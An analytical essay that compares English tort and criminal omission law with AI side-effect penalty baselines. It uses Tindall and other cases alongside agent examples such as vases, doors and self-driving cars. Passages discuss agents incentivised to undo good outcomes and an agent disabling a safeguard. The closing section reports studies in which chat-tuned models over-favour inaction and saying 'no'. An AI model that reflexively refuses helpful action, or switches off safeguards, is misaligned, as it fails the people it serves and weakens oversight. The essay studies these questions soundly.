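English negligence law has a rule for choosing the comparison world, which the UK Supreme Court stated in October 2024 using the word "baseline". Two drivers had died on an icy road that the police had visited and left. The judges had to decide whether the police could be liable for making the road more dangerous, or had only failed to make it safer. People have to pay for careless injuries only if they owed the victim a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable care. Anyone whose conduct could foreseeably injure others normally owes this duty, but someone who merely fails to help normally doesn't, even if helping would have been easy. There are exceptions, such as for people who have promised protection.

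Lawyers used to distinguish acts from omissions, but Burrows (2025), in *Omissions in the Tort of Negligence*, calls it "more illuminating" to distinguish making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit. The older distinction can misclassify cases. For example, a driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake can be described as having done nothing, but the driver should clearly pay when the car rolls into another.

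The opposite mistake is also possible. Steel (2019), in *Rationalising Omissions Liability in Negligence*, imagines a donor whose regular payments fund a brain surgeon's operations. The donor misreads a newspaper article, wrongly concludes that the surgeon has been negligent, and tells the bank to cancel the next payment. The surgeon would have used the money to save a patient, who dies without it. Instructing the bank is an act that foreseeably leads to a death, but Steel thinks it highly unlikely that the donor owed the patient a duty of care.

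The newer wording gives the right answer in both cases only if we know what "worse" is compared with. Cancelling the payment left the patient worse off than if the money had gone through, but no worse off than if the donor had never given anything.

### The ice on the A413

*Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (Leggatt and Burrows, 2024) sets out the facts, some agreed and some only alleged. At about 4.30 a.m. on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall's car slid on black ice on the A413 and rolled into a ditch. Kendall had worked as a road-gritter for ten years and realised that other drivers were in danger. He waved at a passing van and other traffic to make them slow down. He then rang the police and stopped waving during the 13-minute call.

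The first officers arrived at 5.03, and Kendall told them about the ice. They put out a single "police slow" sign, swept up the debris, and asked for a gritter without saying it was urgent. An ambulance took Kendall to hospital. The officers left at 5.26 and took their sign with them. About 20 to 25 minutes later, Carl Bird lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died.

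Tindall's widow, Valerie, sued the chief constable. A disciplinary tribunal had found the officers guilty of misconduct, and the Supreme Court called their failure a serious dereliction of their duty to the public. But a breach of public duty does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation. Her lawyers therefore argued that the road was more dangerous than if the police had never come, because without them Kendall would have kept waving. For the purposes of the appeal, the chief constable accepted that Kendall would have done so.

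The Court of Appeal had rejected this argument because the officers had done nothing negligent that might have led Kendall to leave. The Supreme Court disagreed on the law and held that people owe a duty to help if they know, or ought to know, that someone needs help and that they have discouraged or prevented another person from giving it. The textbook writers Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw call this the "interference principle", but "displaced-helper rule" is a safer name because it avoids confusion with interference by AI agents, which is unrelated. The officers' arrival was enough, whether or not they told Kendall to go, because anyone in his position would expect them to take charge.

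The claim failed because nothing suggested that Kendall had told the police he had been warning traffic or meant to continue. The claimant's lawyers alleged that he had told the call handler about trying to flag down a van, but an injured man might do that to get help for himself. To the police, the judges wrote, "He was a victim, not a rescuer." The officers could not have foreseen that their arrival would end any warnings, so they owed other drivers no duty.

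Katsampouka (2025), in *The Omissions Doctrine after Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, welcomes the displaced-helper rule but suggests that foreseeability was a question of fact that arguably needed a full trial. The judges had considered whether a trial was needed, but thought it fanciful to expect new evidence because ten years had passed and a police complaints investigation, a disciplinary tribunal and an inquest had all examined the events.

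Another commentary, *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, finds two incompatible positions in the judgment. In some passages, the police made matters worse and escape liability only because they could not have known. In others, making matters worse seems to require knowledge, so they never did. The commentary favors separating whether the police made matters worse from whether they could have known. It warns that courts may otherwise start to think that the more foreseeable a harm is, the more it is the defendant's doing. Anyone borrowing the rule as an impact baseline also has to separate the two questions, because whether Kendall would have gone on waving doesn't depend on what the officers knew about him.

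### A slow repair and a sprinkler

In paragraph 44 of the judgment, the judges set the baseline by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had "never embarked on the activity" that led to the claim. They reason that the defendant generally had no duty to begin, so someone who begins and then helps less than they could have has taken nothing away. In a talk that the Privy Council published as *Omissions in Tort Law by Sandy Steel (Oxford University Press, 2024)* (2025), Burrows explained that the comparison in *Tindall* was with the police never having gone to the scene. The judges did not compare the road before and after the officers removed their sign.

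The judges drew the rule from older cases. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a very high tide broke a sea wall, and a public authority repaired it so inefficiently that the claimants' land stayed flooded for 178 days. With reasonable skill, the repair would have taken 14 days. The land was therefore flooded for 164 days longer than it would have been with a competent repair, but no longer than it would have been with no repair. The House of Lords used the second comparison and found the authority not liable. The authority would have been liable only if it had flooded more land or made the flood last longer than it would have without any repair. The hospital in *Barnett* was in a different position because it already owed its patient a duty of care.

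*Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997) combined three claims against fire brigades. One brigade left a site in London without checking the neighbouring premises, where a fire later broke out. Another, in West Yorkshire, failed to save a chapel because it could not get enough water from the hydrants. Neither was liable, because neither had left the owner worse off than if it had stayed away. The Hampshire brigade was liable because it had turned off a building's automatic sprinklers, after which the fire spread and destroyed the premises.

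The trial judge in the Hampshire case found that the building would have survived if the brigade had left the sprinklers on and otherwise fought the fire as it did. But the rule requires a comparison with what would have happened if the brigade had never come, and nobody had shown whether the sprinklers alone would have saved the building. The Court of Appeal put the burden of proof on the brigade. It reasoned from a variation on *East Suffolk* in which the landowner builds a temporary wall and the authority carelessly knocks it down. The authority must pay for the extra flooding unless it can prove that the land would have flooded anyway. The Hampshire brigade lost because it could not prove that the building would have burned down without its intervention.

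*Price Waterhouse* shifted the burden of proof to an employer in a similar way. If an AI agent switches off a safeguard, this approach would put a working safeguard in the baseline unless there was good evidence that it would have failed. The agent would then gain nothing by being pessimistic about the safeguards it disables.

### Handbrakes, red lights and open doors

*Tindall* treats the defendant's activity as a whole, which in the handbrake case is driving. If the driver had not driven that day, the car would not have rolled down the hill, so forgetting the handbrake counts as making matters worse, whether it was an act or an omission.

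The stepwise inaction baseline gives a different result if an AI agent parks the car. Once the agent has released the foot brake and the car is starting to roll, doing nothing for another step also leaves the handbrake off, so the agent isn't penalized for failing to apply it. An inaction rollout would add a penalty earlier, for the danger created when the agent released the foot brake, but the agent incurs that penalty whether or not it then applies the handbrake.

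In a 2020 post, Krakovna (writing as Vika) describes the same fault in an agent that has to drive along a straight road from A to B. The agent accelerates, after which the car keeps its speed unless the agent intervenes. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, a rollout predicts the collision and penalizes the agent for it, even if the agent would later have stopped. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian by default, so running the light adds no penalty, while braking probably would because it departs from the default. In the initial inaction baseline, the car is still at A and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake for as long as braking can help.

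Krakovna's other example is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Lindner and colleagues add a wind that will blow through the open door and knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with a rollout, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. If it had never set out for the shop, the door would be shut and the vase safe. Compared with that outcome, closing the door removes the harm.

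In all three cases the legal rule agrees with the initial inaction baseline because both go back to a time before the agent created the hazard, so the agent remains answerable until the hazard has passed. The two can differ if the activity was already under way. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the start means letting the car crash. The legal rule's "never embarked" more naturally means that the human kept driving. In this respect the rule is closer to the older version of the initial inaction baseline, in which nobody ever turns the agent on.

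### Whether offsetting comes back

The initial inaction baseline gave an agent that had rescued a vase from a conveyor belt a reason to put it back. A legal rule that resembles this baseline doesn't give the rescuer that reason, because courts count only losses and an intact vase isn't a loss to anyone. The AI penalty can also be made to count only losses.

A one-sided rule removes the reason to smash the vase without supplying a reason to leave it alone. The officers on the A413 made the road safer by putting out a sign, then returned the road to its earlier state by taking the sign away. Mrs Tindall's lawyers at times suggested that this temporary protection created a duty. The judges called any such argument untenable, because starting to help and then stopping creates no duty. They relied partly on *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), in which a highway authority that had once painted "slow"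 on the road before a sharp crest had no duty to repaint the word after it disappeared. Read literally, the judges' rule would let an agent return the vase to the belt.

In a commentary for the barristers' chambers 12KBW, Swoboda objects that an officer who removes his own warning sign owes no duty, whereas an officer who removes an identical sign left by someone else has made matters worse. In both cases the removal leads to the crash. Swoboda would prefer either a duty that matches a public body's responsibilities or an openly stated immunity.

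The baseline explains the difference, since without the police the stranger's sign would still be there and the police's own sign would not. Steel's example of the donor suggests why that result might be desirable in law. If stopping help counted as harm, anyone who started giving would have to continue, and so would lose control of their own resources. This argument works well for donors but less clearly for machines, because most of the reasons Steel gives for the general rule concern people's freedom or their ownership of their bodies and property. An AI agent's owner may have such interests in what the agent does, but those interests hardly justify the agent in smashing a vase it has just saved.

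### Steel's search for a better baseline

*Tindall* cites Steel's article for the difficulty of identifying the baseline. Steel considers five definitions, and the rejected ones are useful to anyone designing an AI impact penalty.

One possible baseline for judging the victim's position is a world in which the defendant never existed. Suppose someone saves your life when nobody else would have, and later runs you over through careless driving. You are no worse off than if that person had never lived, so a baseline set that far back would excuse the injury because of the earlier rescue. The rule in *Tindall* avoids this result only if the rescue and the driving are separate activities.

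Steel then tries looking for any moment when the victim would have been better off without the defendant. This test makes the careless driver liable, but it also makes the donor liable, because the payment would have gone through if the donor had vanished just before cancelling it.

A third definition compares the victim's position with the one they were entitled to be in. Steel rejects it as uninformative, because the general rule is supposed to determine what people are entitled to. The same objection applies to the suggestion that an AI baseline should describe what ought to happen, since a designer with a full account of what the agent owed everyone could use that account directly.

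Steel eventually accepts a definition on which a defendant makes matters worse if the victim suffered damage that they would not have suffered without the defendant's body or resources at the time of the careless conduct. "Damage" here means a particular injury, not a worse position overall. Steel added this because of a case in which a rescuer pulls a drowning stranger out of the water, throws him in the air to make a more dramatic video, and causes a brain injury when the stranger's head hits a pipe. The stranger would have died without the rescuer, so the injury leaves him no worse off overall, but it is still damage that he would not otherwise have suffered. For an AI penalty, this would mean counting each harm separately, so that an agent could not offset a harm with a large benefit.

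The phrase "at the time" makes Steel's definition resemble the stepwise baseline, but his definition also removes the defendant's property, not just the latest action. If we remove the agent and its car just before the red light, the pedestrian is safe, so the collision counts as making matters worse. If we remove the agent after it has put the rescued vase on somebody else's shelf, the vase stays there, so returning it to the belt also counts. Neither inaction baseline gets both cases right.

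The open door is a harder case because the door is part of the house. If the agent is removed after it has opened the door, the door stays open, and the broken vase would not count against the agent. Lawyers can reach the right answer through an exception for people who fail to deal with a risk they created, but a designer would have to add that exception separately.

| Harm | *Tindall*: agent never began the activity | Stepwise inaction, once the hazard is under way | Steel: agent and its property absent at that moment |
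|---|---|---|---|
| Car rolls because the handbrake is off | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Car hits the pedestrian at the red light | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| Wind through the open door breaks a vase | Counts | Does not count | Does not count without an added rule |
| Agent puts a rescued vase back on the belt | Does not count if it is all one activity | Counts, with a rollout | Counts if the vase was not on the agent's property |

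The last entry needs its condition because of another of Steel's examples. A drowning man climbs into a stranger's boat, which has a trapdoor. He would have drowned without the boat, so under the definition the owner seems free to open the trapdoor. Steel accepts that this cannot be right and proposes an exception for people already under the protection of someone else's property. A vase resting in the robot's own tray would need the same exception. To apply Steel's version, an agent must also know what belongs to whom, which is a legal fact rather than a physical one.

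### How much to delete

The rule in *Tindall* depends on how broadly a court defines "the activity". In December 2019 Eva Cobija Sintes, who was heavily pregnant, broke her ankle when she tripped over poles that an unidentified trader had left in Whitechapel Market. The council, Tower Hamlets, licensed the traders and its officers inspected the market, but according to Farrar's Building, the chambers of the council's barrister, there was no late inspection that day because of staffing levels. Cobija Sintes argued that the council had done more than fail to act, because it had actively licensed the traders.

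The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in June 2026. Erridge (2026), in *Public Authorities, Omissions and the Limits of Liability*, reports that the court applied the baseline from *Tindall* and found that the trader could still have left the poles there if the council had done nothing. Solicitors Journal's *Cobija Sintes v Tower Hamlets* adds that nothing suggested the trader would have behaved differently.

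That is plainly true if the activity is inspecting the market. But if the activity is licensing the market, without it there might be no stalls or poles. The court had good reason to prefer the narrower description, because the wider one could make a regulator answerable for almost anything a licence-holder does. But the phrase "never embarked on the activity" doesn't settle which description to use. The same problem arises with an AI agent that approves other programs' requests for access to a database. If the agent didn't review a particular request, that request might wait or go through automatically, but without the whole approval system the programs might have no access at all.

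Courts also have to decide whose activity to remove from the counterfactual. In *OLL v Secretary of State for Transport* (1997), the coastguard sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area during a search for canoeists, and four children died. The judge thought it would be nonsensical to hold the coastguard liable for misdirecting the Navy's helicopter but not its own. The judges in *Tindall* said the case was wrongly decided. The Navy was a separate legal person and would have been searching without the coastguard, so misdirecting its helicopter arguably left the canoeists worse off.

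Muurman describes a case against Wiltshire Police with the opposite outcome, in which a detective sergeant kept a child abuse investigation that better-qualified officers could have taken. The Court of Appeal held that this made matters no worse than if the police had not been involved at all. By analogy, an AI agent that blocks a rescue by another company's agent has made matters worse, but one that blocks a rescue by its own operator's second agent may not have, even if the two agents run identical software and the victim suffers the same harm.

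### Helpers who would have come

Philosophers call it "double prevention" when someone prevents something that would have prevented a harm. The Hampshire brigade did this when it stopped the sprinklers, and the police did it when they stopped Kendall's warnings. The judges in *Tindall* saw no material difference between diverting an object and diverting a person.

In cases involving other people, "doing nothing" can mean being present but idle, or not being there at all. Suppose that the officers had driven to the A413 and sat in their van. Kendall would probably still have stopped waving, because he would have assumed that they were dealing with the ice. Comparing what the officers did with sitting there idle therefore leaves out the loss of his warnings. To count that loss, we have to compare what they did with what would have happened if they had not been there.

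The same could happen in a hospital that installs an AI system to watch for deteriorating patients. The nurses trust the system and stop making their hourly rounds, and one night it misses a patient whom a nurse would have found. The baseline has to be a ward without the system, because in a ward where the system is installed but raises no alarm, the nurses would still have stopped their rounds and the patient would still have died. Under *Tindall*, the system's operator would be answerable only if it knew, or ought to have known, that the rounds had stopped.

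Some commentators would apply the displaced-helper rule much more widely. Joanna Michael rang the police at 2.29 one morning to report that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back to kill her. A call handler gave the call too low a priority, and the police arrived 22 minutes later to find that he had stabbed her to death. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the police owed her no duty of care. University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Old Chestnuts, New Problems* (2025) argues that the rule in *Tindall* could have changed the result, because she might have rung friends or neighbours, fled, or barricaded the door if nobody had taken her call. The article accepts that the rule mentions only help from someone else, but sees no reason to exclude a victim's own efforts. The sprinkler case supports this, since nobody was giving help there.

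This seems right as an account of leaving someone worse off. But almost every emergency call displaces some other attempt to get help, so the rule could leave little of the general principle that the police owe no duty to rescue. Courts have so far limited the rule by requiring proof. In *Woodcock v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire*, the police had asked neighbours to ring them if a woman's violent former partner appeared. A neighbour did, but the police failed to warn the woman, and he stabbed her before they arrived. Muurman reports that she had to prove that the police had stopped someone else from helping, and could not. The UK Supreme Court refused her permission to appeal in *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police (Respondent) v Woodcock (Appellant)* (2025), although the issues she raised there were control and assumed responsibility.

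### When nobody remembers the alternative

The police spent 23 minutes on the A413, and it isn't hard to imagine the same morning without them. It is much harder to imagine a city without an AI system that has dispatched its ambulances for ten years. Suppose the human dispatchers have retired, their control room has closed, and the hospitals have rearranged their services around the system. One night the system sends an ambulance to the wrong address and a patient dies.

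If we imagine the system vanishing that evening, no ambulance goes anywhere, and almost any performance looks good by comparison. Imagining instead that the city never installed it means working out ten years of alternative history, and nobody can say which ambulance would have been nearest.

Courts usually compare a police response with no response to that incident, not with a country that never had a police force. The same kind of baseline is too lenient on an AI system that has been deployed for a long time. The more completely the system has displaced its alternatives, the worse off people would be if it suddenly disappeared, and the more harm it can do before anyone counts as worse off. Steel's definition has the same weakness, because it also removes the defendant only at the time of the careless conduct.

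*Mercer v South Eastern & Chatham Railway* (1922) shows how a court can allow for dependence when the alternative is simple. The company had no obligation to lock its gates when trains were passing, but it regularly did. One day it left a gate unlocked, and the claimant was injured. The company was liable because people who knew of the practice would take an unlocked gate as a sign that no train was coming. Steel regards the defendant in such cases as making the victim worse off, since without the practice an unlocked gate would not have given people false reassurance. The alternative is harder to specify for a city that has lost the ability to dispatch its own ambulances.

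When neither side can reconstruct the alternative, the side with the burden of proof loses. Under the approach in the Hampshire case, the operator would have to prove that the patient would have died anyway, whereas under *Woodcock* the patient's family would have to prove what the missing dispatchers would have done. An operator could reduce the problem by keeping human dispatchers in one district as a real comparison, but it would have to start before they had all retired.

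## Duties to act and the cost of doing nothing

The rule in *Tindall* depends on the principle that people normally have no duty to help. In England and most American states, a strong swimmer who sees a stranger drowning can walk away without committing a crime or owing the family anything. Abraham and Kendrick (2023) note that a bystander is also not liable for failing to rescue a pedestrian hit by a careless driver.

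Under an inaction baseline, an agent is penalized for departing from what would have happened if it had done nothing. An agent that does nothing therefore receives no penalty, however many people it could have saved from drowning. Courts start from a similar rule, that there is generally no liability for failing to act, but they make exceptions that depend on who the defendant is and what the defendant has already done.

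### Why strangers may walk away

One reason for the rule is liberty. A ban on hitting people leaves us free to do almost anything else, whereas a duty to help everyone we could help might take up the whole day. Babcock (2025), in *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability*, points out that failing to give to a soup kitchen may well be a but-for cause of a death by starvation. Even someone who saves a life fails to save another elsewhere. And since serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, under a duty to help, learning how cheaply malaria nets save children would move a person closer to guilt.

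The argument that duties to act restrict liberty is a good one against a duty to do as much good as possible. It is much weaker against a duty to pull a child out of a shallow pond, when the rescuer would only get wet shoes. For AI agents, the liberty at stake is mostly the user's, because an assistant that had to help everyone it could reach would never finish the user's task, such as booking a flight. The law counts a failure to act as an omission only if the person was physically able to act, but that limit excludes little for a capable agent with internet access.

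A second reason is that there may be no limit on who is liable. If a hundred people watch from the beach, any of them could object to being singled out, which Lord Hoffmann called the "why pick on me?" argument in *Stovin v Wise* (1996). But courts often hold several people liable for one injury, so the number of bystanders alone is a poor excuse. Babcock sees no causal reason to blame a bystander at an assault but not somebody further away who could also have prevented it. He accepts that the bystander's knowledge distinguishes the two, and a legislature could limit liability on that basis.

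The remaining difficulty is proof. Babcock argues that a court can trace a broken nose to a fist without imagining anything, but can connect an omission to a harm only by imagining an event that never happened. *Grimstad*, with its missing life preservers, shows how uncertain that can be. This uncertainty is a reason to acquit when the evidence is poor, but it doesn't explain why an adult standing over a toddler face down in a paddling pool should have no duty to help. Courts already decide what would have happened when the adult is a parent or a lifeguard.

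### When the law requires action

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, which the American Law Institute drafts to summarise American tort law for judges, sets out the general rule and its exceptions in eight sections. Section 37 contains the rule, headed "No Duty of Care with Respect to Risks Not Created by Actor", and the other seven list the circumstances in which a person must act anyway. The Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it, and Schwartz and Appel (2011), in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*, note that a Delaware court had declined to adopt any of it.

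| Section | What creates the duty | Example | What an agent's designer would have to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | A statute requires protective action | A landlord and broken locks, where a local law requires working ones | Which laws apply to the agent's work |
| 39 | The person's earlier conduct created a continuing risk | A driver after a collision, whoever was at fault | Which dangers come from the agent's own past actions |
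| 40 | A special relationship with the person at risk | A school and its students | Who depends on the agent |
| 41 | A special relationship with the person who poses the risk | A parent and a young child | Whom or what the agent supervises |
| 42 | A promise or attempt to provide protection | A firm that inspects a client's lift | Which protective jobs the agent has taken on |
| 43 | The same, where a third party is at risk | That firm and the client's visitors | Who else relies on those jobs |
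| 44 | Taking charge of a helpless person | Someone who lifts an unconscious stranger into a car | Who is in the agent's care |

A designer could not settle the matter by copying this list into a program, because the relationships in section 40 are only examples. The drafters left courts free to recognise others and suggested family members as a likely addition. Schwartz and Appel oppose parts of the chapter because they fear it will expand liability too far.

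The boundary between the general rule and section 39 is also less clear than it looks, because it depends on what "creating a risk" means. Stapleton (2009), in *The Restatement's Risk Architecture*, quotes a 2004 draft under which any conduct that factually causes physical harm necessarily created a risk of that harm. A judge who took this literally would have to determine what the person caused, which requires a comparison world, before deciding whether there was a duty.

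Criminal courts have developed a similar list. In *Jones v. United States* (1962), a baby boy died of malnutrition after living in the home of Mary Jones, a friend of his mother. A jury convicted Jones of involuntary manslaughter, but the appeal court reversed the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they must first find that she had a legal duty to care for him. The court named four sources of such a duty: a statute, a status relationship, a contract, and voluntarily taking on the care of a helpless person while secluding them from others who might help.

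The status exception covers ship's captains, for example. In *United States v. Knowles* (1864), the court held that a commander must do everything consistent with the safety of the ship to rescue someone who falls overboard. But the exception did not cover the defendant in *People v. Beardsley* (1907), a married man who got no help for his mistress after she took morphine. The court held that he had no legal duty to her, reasoning that nobody would convict a man for failing to rescue a male drinking companion. Had she been his wife, he would have owed her a duty, even if the physical events had been identical.

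People can also take on a duty through their own conduct. In *State v. Gargus* (2013), a Missouri court found that a daughter had assumed the care of her helpless mother partly by presenting herself as the main caregiver. Babcock explains such cases by how the conduct affects others who might have helped, an explanation similar to the displaced-helper rule.

Control of dangerous premises can also create a duty to act. After a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people, the state's highest court upheld the owner's manslaughter convictions in *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), although he was in hospital on the night of the fire. He owed the customers he invited a duty of care, which included providing adequate exits. By contrast, in *State v. White* (1987), a Connecticut court held that a landlord could not be guilty of negligent homicide for failing to install smoke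 detectors, because no law required them.

*R v Miller* (1983) is the leading English case on people who create a danger. James Miller, who was squatting in a house in Birmingham, fell asleep with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room, and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. Miller had not dropped the cigarette deliberately or recklessly, and once he knew of the danger, he merely failed to deal with it. The House of Lords still upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire himself and then ignored it.

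*Miller* and section 39 fill the gap that the open door case exposed in Steel's definition of making matters worse. Under them, an agent that has opened a door must consider whether to close it, even if opening it was reasonable. To apply this rule, the agent needs a record of its own past effects, which the stepwise inaction baseline discards.

The vase on the conveyor belt has a legal counterpart. Wayne LaFave's treatise on criminal law, which Babcock quotes, considers an unconscious person lying on a railway line. A stranger may leave them there, but a stranger who lifts them clear and then lays them back down is guilty of homicide if the train kills them. Babcock points out that this is hard to reconcile with a but-for test. If lifting and laying down are a single act, the person would have died without it. If laying down is a separate act, it caused the death. The first description matches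 the initial inaction baseline, under which the stranger did not cause the death, and the second matches the stepwise baseline, under which they did. Section 44 avoids the choice by requiring a rescuer to take reasonable care before abandoning someone who is still in imminent peril.

### Laws that require rescue

Some places require strangers to help. Their statutes show that legislators can write a limited duty but agree little about how important it is.

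| Law | Who must help | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont, title 12, section 519 | Anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm | $100 fine |
| Minnesota, section 604A.01 | Anyone at the scene of an emergency who knows that another person faces or has suffered grave physical harm | $300 fine |
| German Criminal Code, section 323c | Anyone who can reasonably help in an accident or emergency | One year in prison |
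| French Penal Code, article 223-6 | Anyone who could help a person in peril, directly or by calling for help | Five years in prison and a €75,000 fine |

All four excuse people who could help only by endangering themselves. Vermont and Germany also excuse people if helping would conflict with other important duties. These exceptions answer most of the objection that a duty to help restricts liberty. The duty also applies only to people who know of the emergency or are present, which limits the number of possible defendants.

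Rescue statutes punish bystanders for failing to help, without treating them as killers. A Vermonter who watches a stranger drown risks a $100 fine, not a homicide charge. Babcock notes that European and Latin American lawyers distinguish this offence from "commission by omission", in which someone such as a parent is held responsible for a death as if they had caused it. A prosecutor using a rescue statute therefore does not need to prove that help would have worked.

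Designers of AI agents can make the same separation. Tong and colleagues kept their side-effect penalty and added a separate reward for improving another person's situation, which is roughly what a rescue statute does. This leaves the baseline unchanged. The designer must then choose the size of the reward, and the gap between penalties of $100 and five years in prison suggests that reasonable people will disagree about it.

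### The Crumbley convictions

On 30 November 2021, fifteen-year-old Ethan Crumbley shot and killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan. In 2024, two juries convicted his parents, Jennifer and James, of involuntary manslaughter. Babcock describes this as the first time a student's parents were criminally liable for a school shooting. Each received a sentence of ten to fifteen years.

Much of the case concerned what the parents had failed to do. They had not sought professional help for their son, despite alarming signs and his own requests for medical attention. They had left him at school a few hours before the shooting, although a counsellor urged them to take him out. They had also not secured the handgun they had given him.

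The convictions fit an existing exception, parents' duty to control their children, but extend it a long way. Babcock argues that courts generally do, and should, punish an omission only when it follows an earlier act by the same person that helped to cause the harm. He fits parents into this pattern by reasoning that their choices are but-for causes of everything their child does. This reasoning is too broad, because it applies equally to the parents and grandparents of every criminal. The gift of the gun is a far better candidate for the earlier act.

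The case also shows that an omission can be compared with many alternative worlds. The parents could have locked up the gun, taken their son home that morning, or found him a doctor months earlier, and each action had its own chance of preventing the shooting. Someone must decide what the parents ought to have done before anyone can say what would have happened if they had acted.

### Whether an omission can cause anything

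Some philosophers think the law is wrong to describe omissions as causes. Michael Moore, the best known of them, holds that causation is a real relation that does not depend on what anyone thinks or values. Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, reports that Moore denies this relation is counterfactual dependence but leaves open whether it is something like a transfer of energy or cannot be broken down further. If causation is a transfer of energy, a swimmer who stays on the beach does not cause the drowning, because no energy passes from the swimmer to the person who drowns.

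Moore treats counterfactual dependence as a separate ground for blame, so the swimmer may still be responsible. A lifeguard, for example, can be to blame for a death they could have prevented but did not cause.

Jonathan Schaffer replies that in many guns, pulling the trigger removes a catch that was holding back a spring, and the finger supplies no energy to the bullet. If absences cannot be causes, then pulling the trigger of such a gun does not cause the victim's death, which is very hard to believe. Moore can answer that some cases of this kind count as causing and others as merely allowing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts make the same distinction. But drawing the line there requires a reason, and the transfer of energy doesn't provide one.

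Counting absences as causes has its own cost, because there are so many of them. The encyclopedia adds to its list of conditions for the defeat of the Spanish Armada that no Martian spaceships came to help the Spanish. This leads to the charge of circularity, which runs as follows:

1. When someone drowns, the death depends on the inaction of everyone who could have prevented it.
2. We call only a few of these people's omissions causes. We name the lifeguard, for example, and not the sunbathers.
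3. The lifeguard differs from the sunbathers in having had a duty to act.
4. Causation is supposed to help explain why someone is responsible for a harm. It can't do that if we must know people's responsibilities before we can identify the cause.

Moore would reject the argument early on by denying that any of these omissions is a cause. He calls it a crude mistake to think that a legal duty can turn a non-cause into a cause. Schaffer's side can accept the first step, count every omission as a cause, and treat the second step as a fact about which causes we bother to mention. Halpern and Hitchcock, who rank possible worlds by how normal they are, can accept the third step and deny that the fourth is a problem, since they think ordinary judgements of causation already involve norms.

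A court can avoid the circularity whichever of them is right. It first decides from a contract, a statute or a relationship that the lifeguard had a duty, and then works out what would have happened if the lifeguard had performed it. The court in *Barnett* followed this order, and the hospital's duty did not depend on its having caused the death. The argument is a more serious problem for an impact baseline, because its designers hoped to identify what an agent is responsible for without first saying what the agent ought to do.

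The penalty for inaction depends on which omissions count as causes. If none do, an idle agent has no impact, even if it is a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown. If all do, an agent has an impact on every misfortune it could have prevented but didn't, and its penalty is enormous whatever it does. Penalising the lifeguard but not a sunbather who also fails to help requires telling the agent whether it has a duty to act, so "doing nothing" is a neutral baseline only for an agent that has no duties.

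### A car with nobody steering

Doing nothing can be harmful when a system already controls something dangerous. Lindner and colleagues observe that inaction is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot but probably means a crash for a system driving on a highway.

Suppose an agent takes over a car travelling at a speed v of 70 mph, or about 31 metres per second, as it enters a gentle bend with a radius R of 1,000 metres. "Doing nothing" means holding the wheel straight. After t seconds the car has drifted sideways by roughly v²t²/2R, or about 0.49t² metres. A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.65 metres wide has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it leaves its lane after about 1.4 seconds.

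In the initial inaction baseline, the car crashes almost as soon as the agent takes over. Continued safe driving departs from that baseline, and the penalty grows with each passenger who survives. A distance measure that counts only losses would remove the penalty for safe driving, but it would also remove the penalty for a careless crash, because the passengers are hurt in the baseline too.

The stepwise baseline's failure is harder to notice. If the agent acts ten times a second, one step without steering moves the car about half a centimetre off its line, which barely counts as an impact. An inaction rollout doesn't help, because it simulates the agent doing nothing after its next action. The car then leaves the road whether or not that action is a good correction, so the two futures are much the same. The agent's only reason to keep steering is the task reward.

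Babcock imagines someone who sets off for work without noticing that a neighbour's dog is tied to the back of the car. Lawyers have no special difficulty with this case. The driver commits no crime until he finds out, but driving on after that is plainly criminal. The stepwise baseline, however, would count driving on as doing nothing. The captain in *Knowles* was in a similar position, since a ship under sail leaves a man behind unless somebody gives an order.

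Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. The experts would also have to decide what "safe" requires. Stopping in the fast lane may protect a passenger who has fallen ill but endanger the drivers behind. Driving on to the next exit reverses the risks. To choose, the experts must decide what the driver owes the passenger and the other drivers, much as a judge does when describing the careful driver in the comparison world.

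### How language models judge omissions

Agents built on language models have their own tendencies when making these decisions. People often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether models show the same bias.

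*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). In the dilemmas, the models reportedly favoured inaction more strongly than the people did, even when acting might have helped more people. Later experiments repeated the result with reworded dilemmas and with everyday problems from Reddit.

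The effect is clearest in questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. Separately, the models favoured the word "no". Reversing the wording of a question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7.

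The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, unlike both the version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

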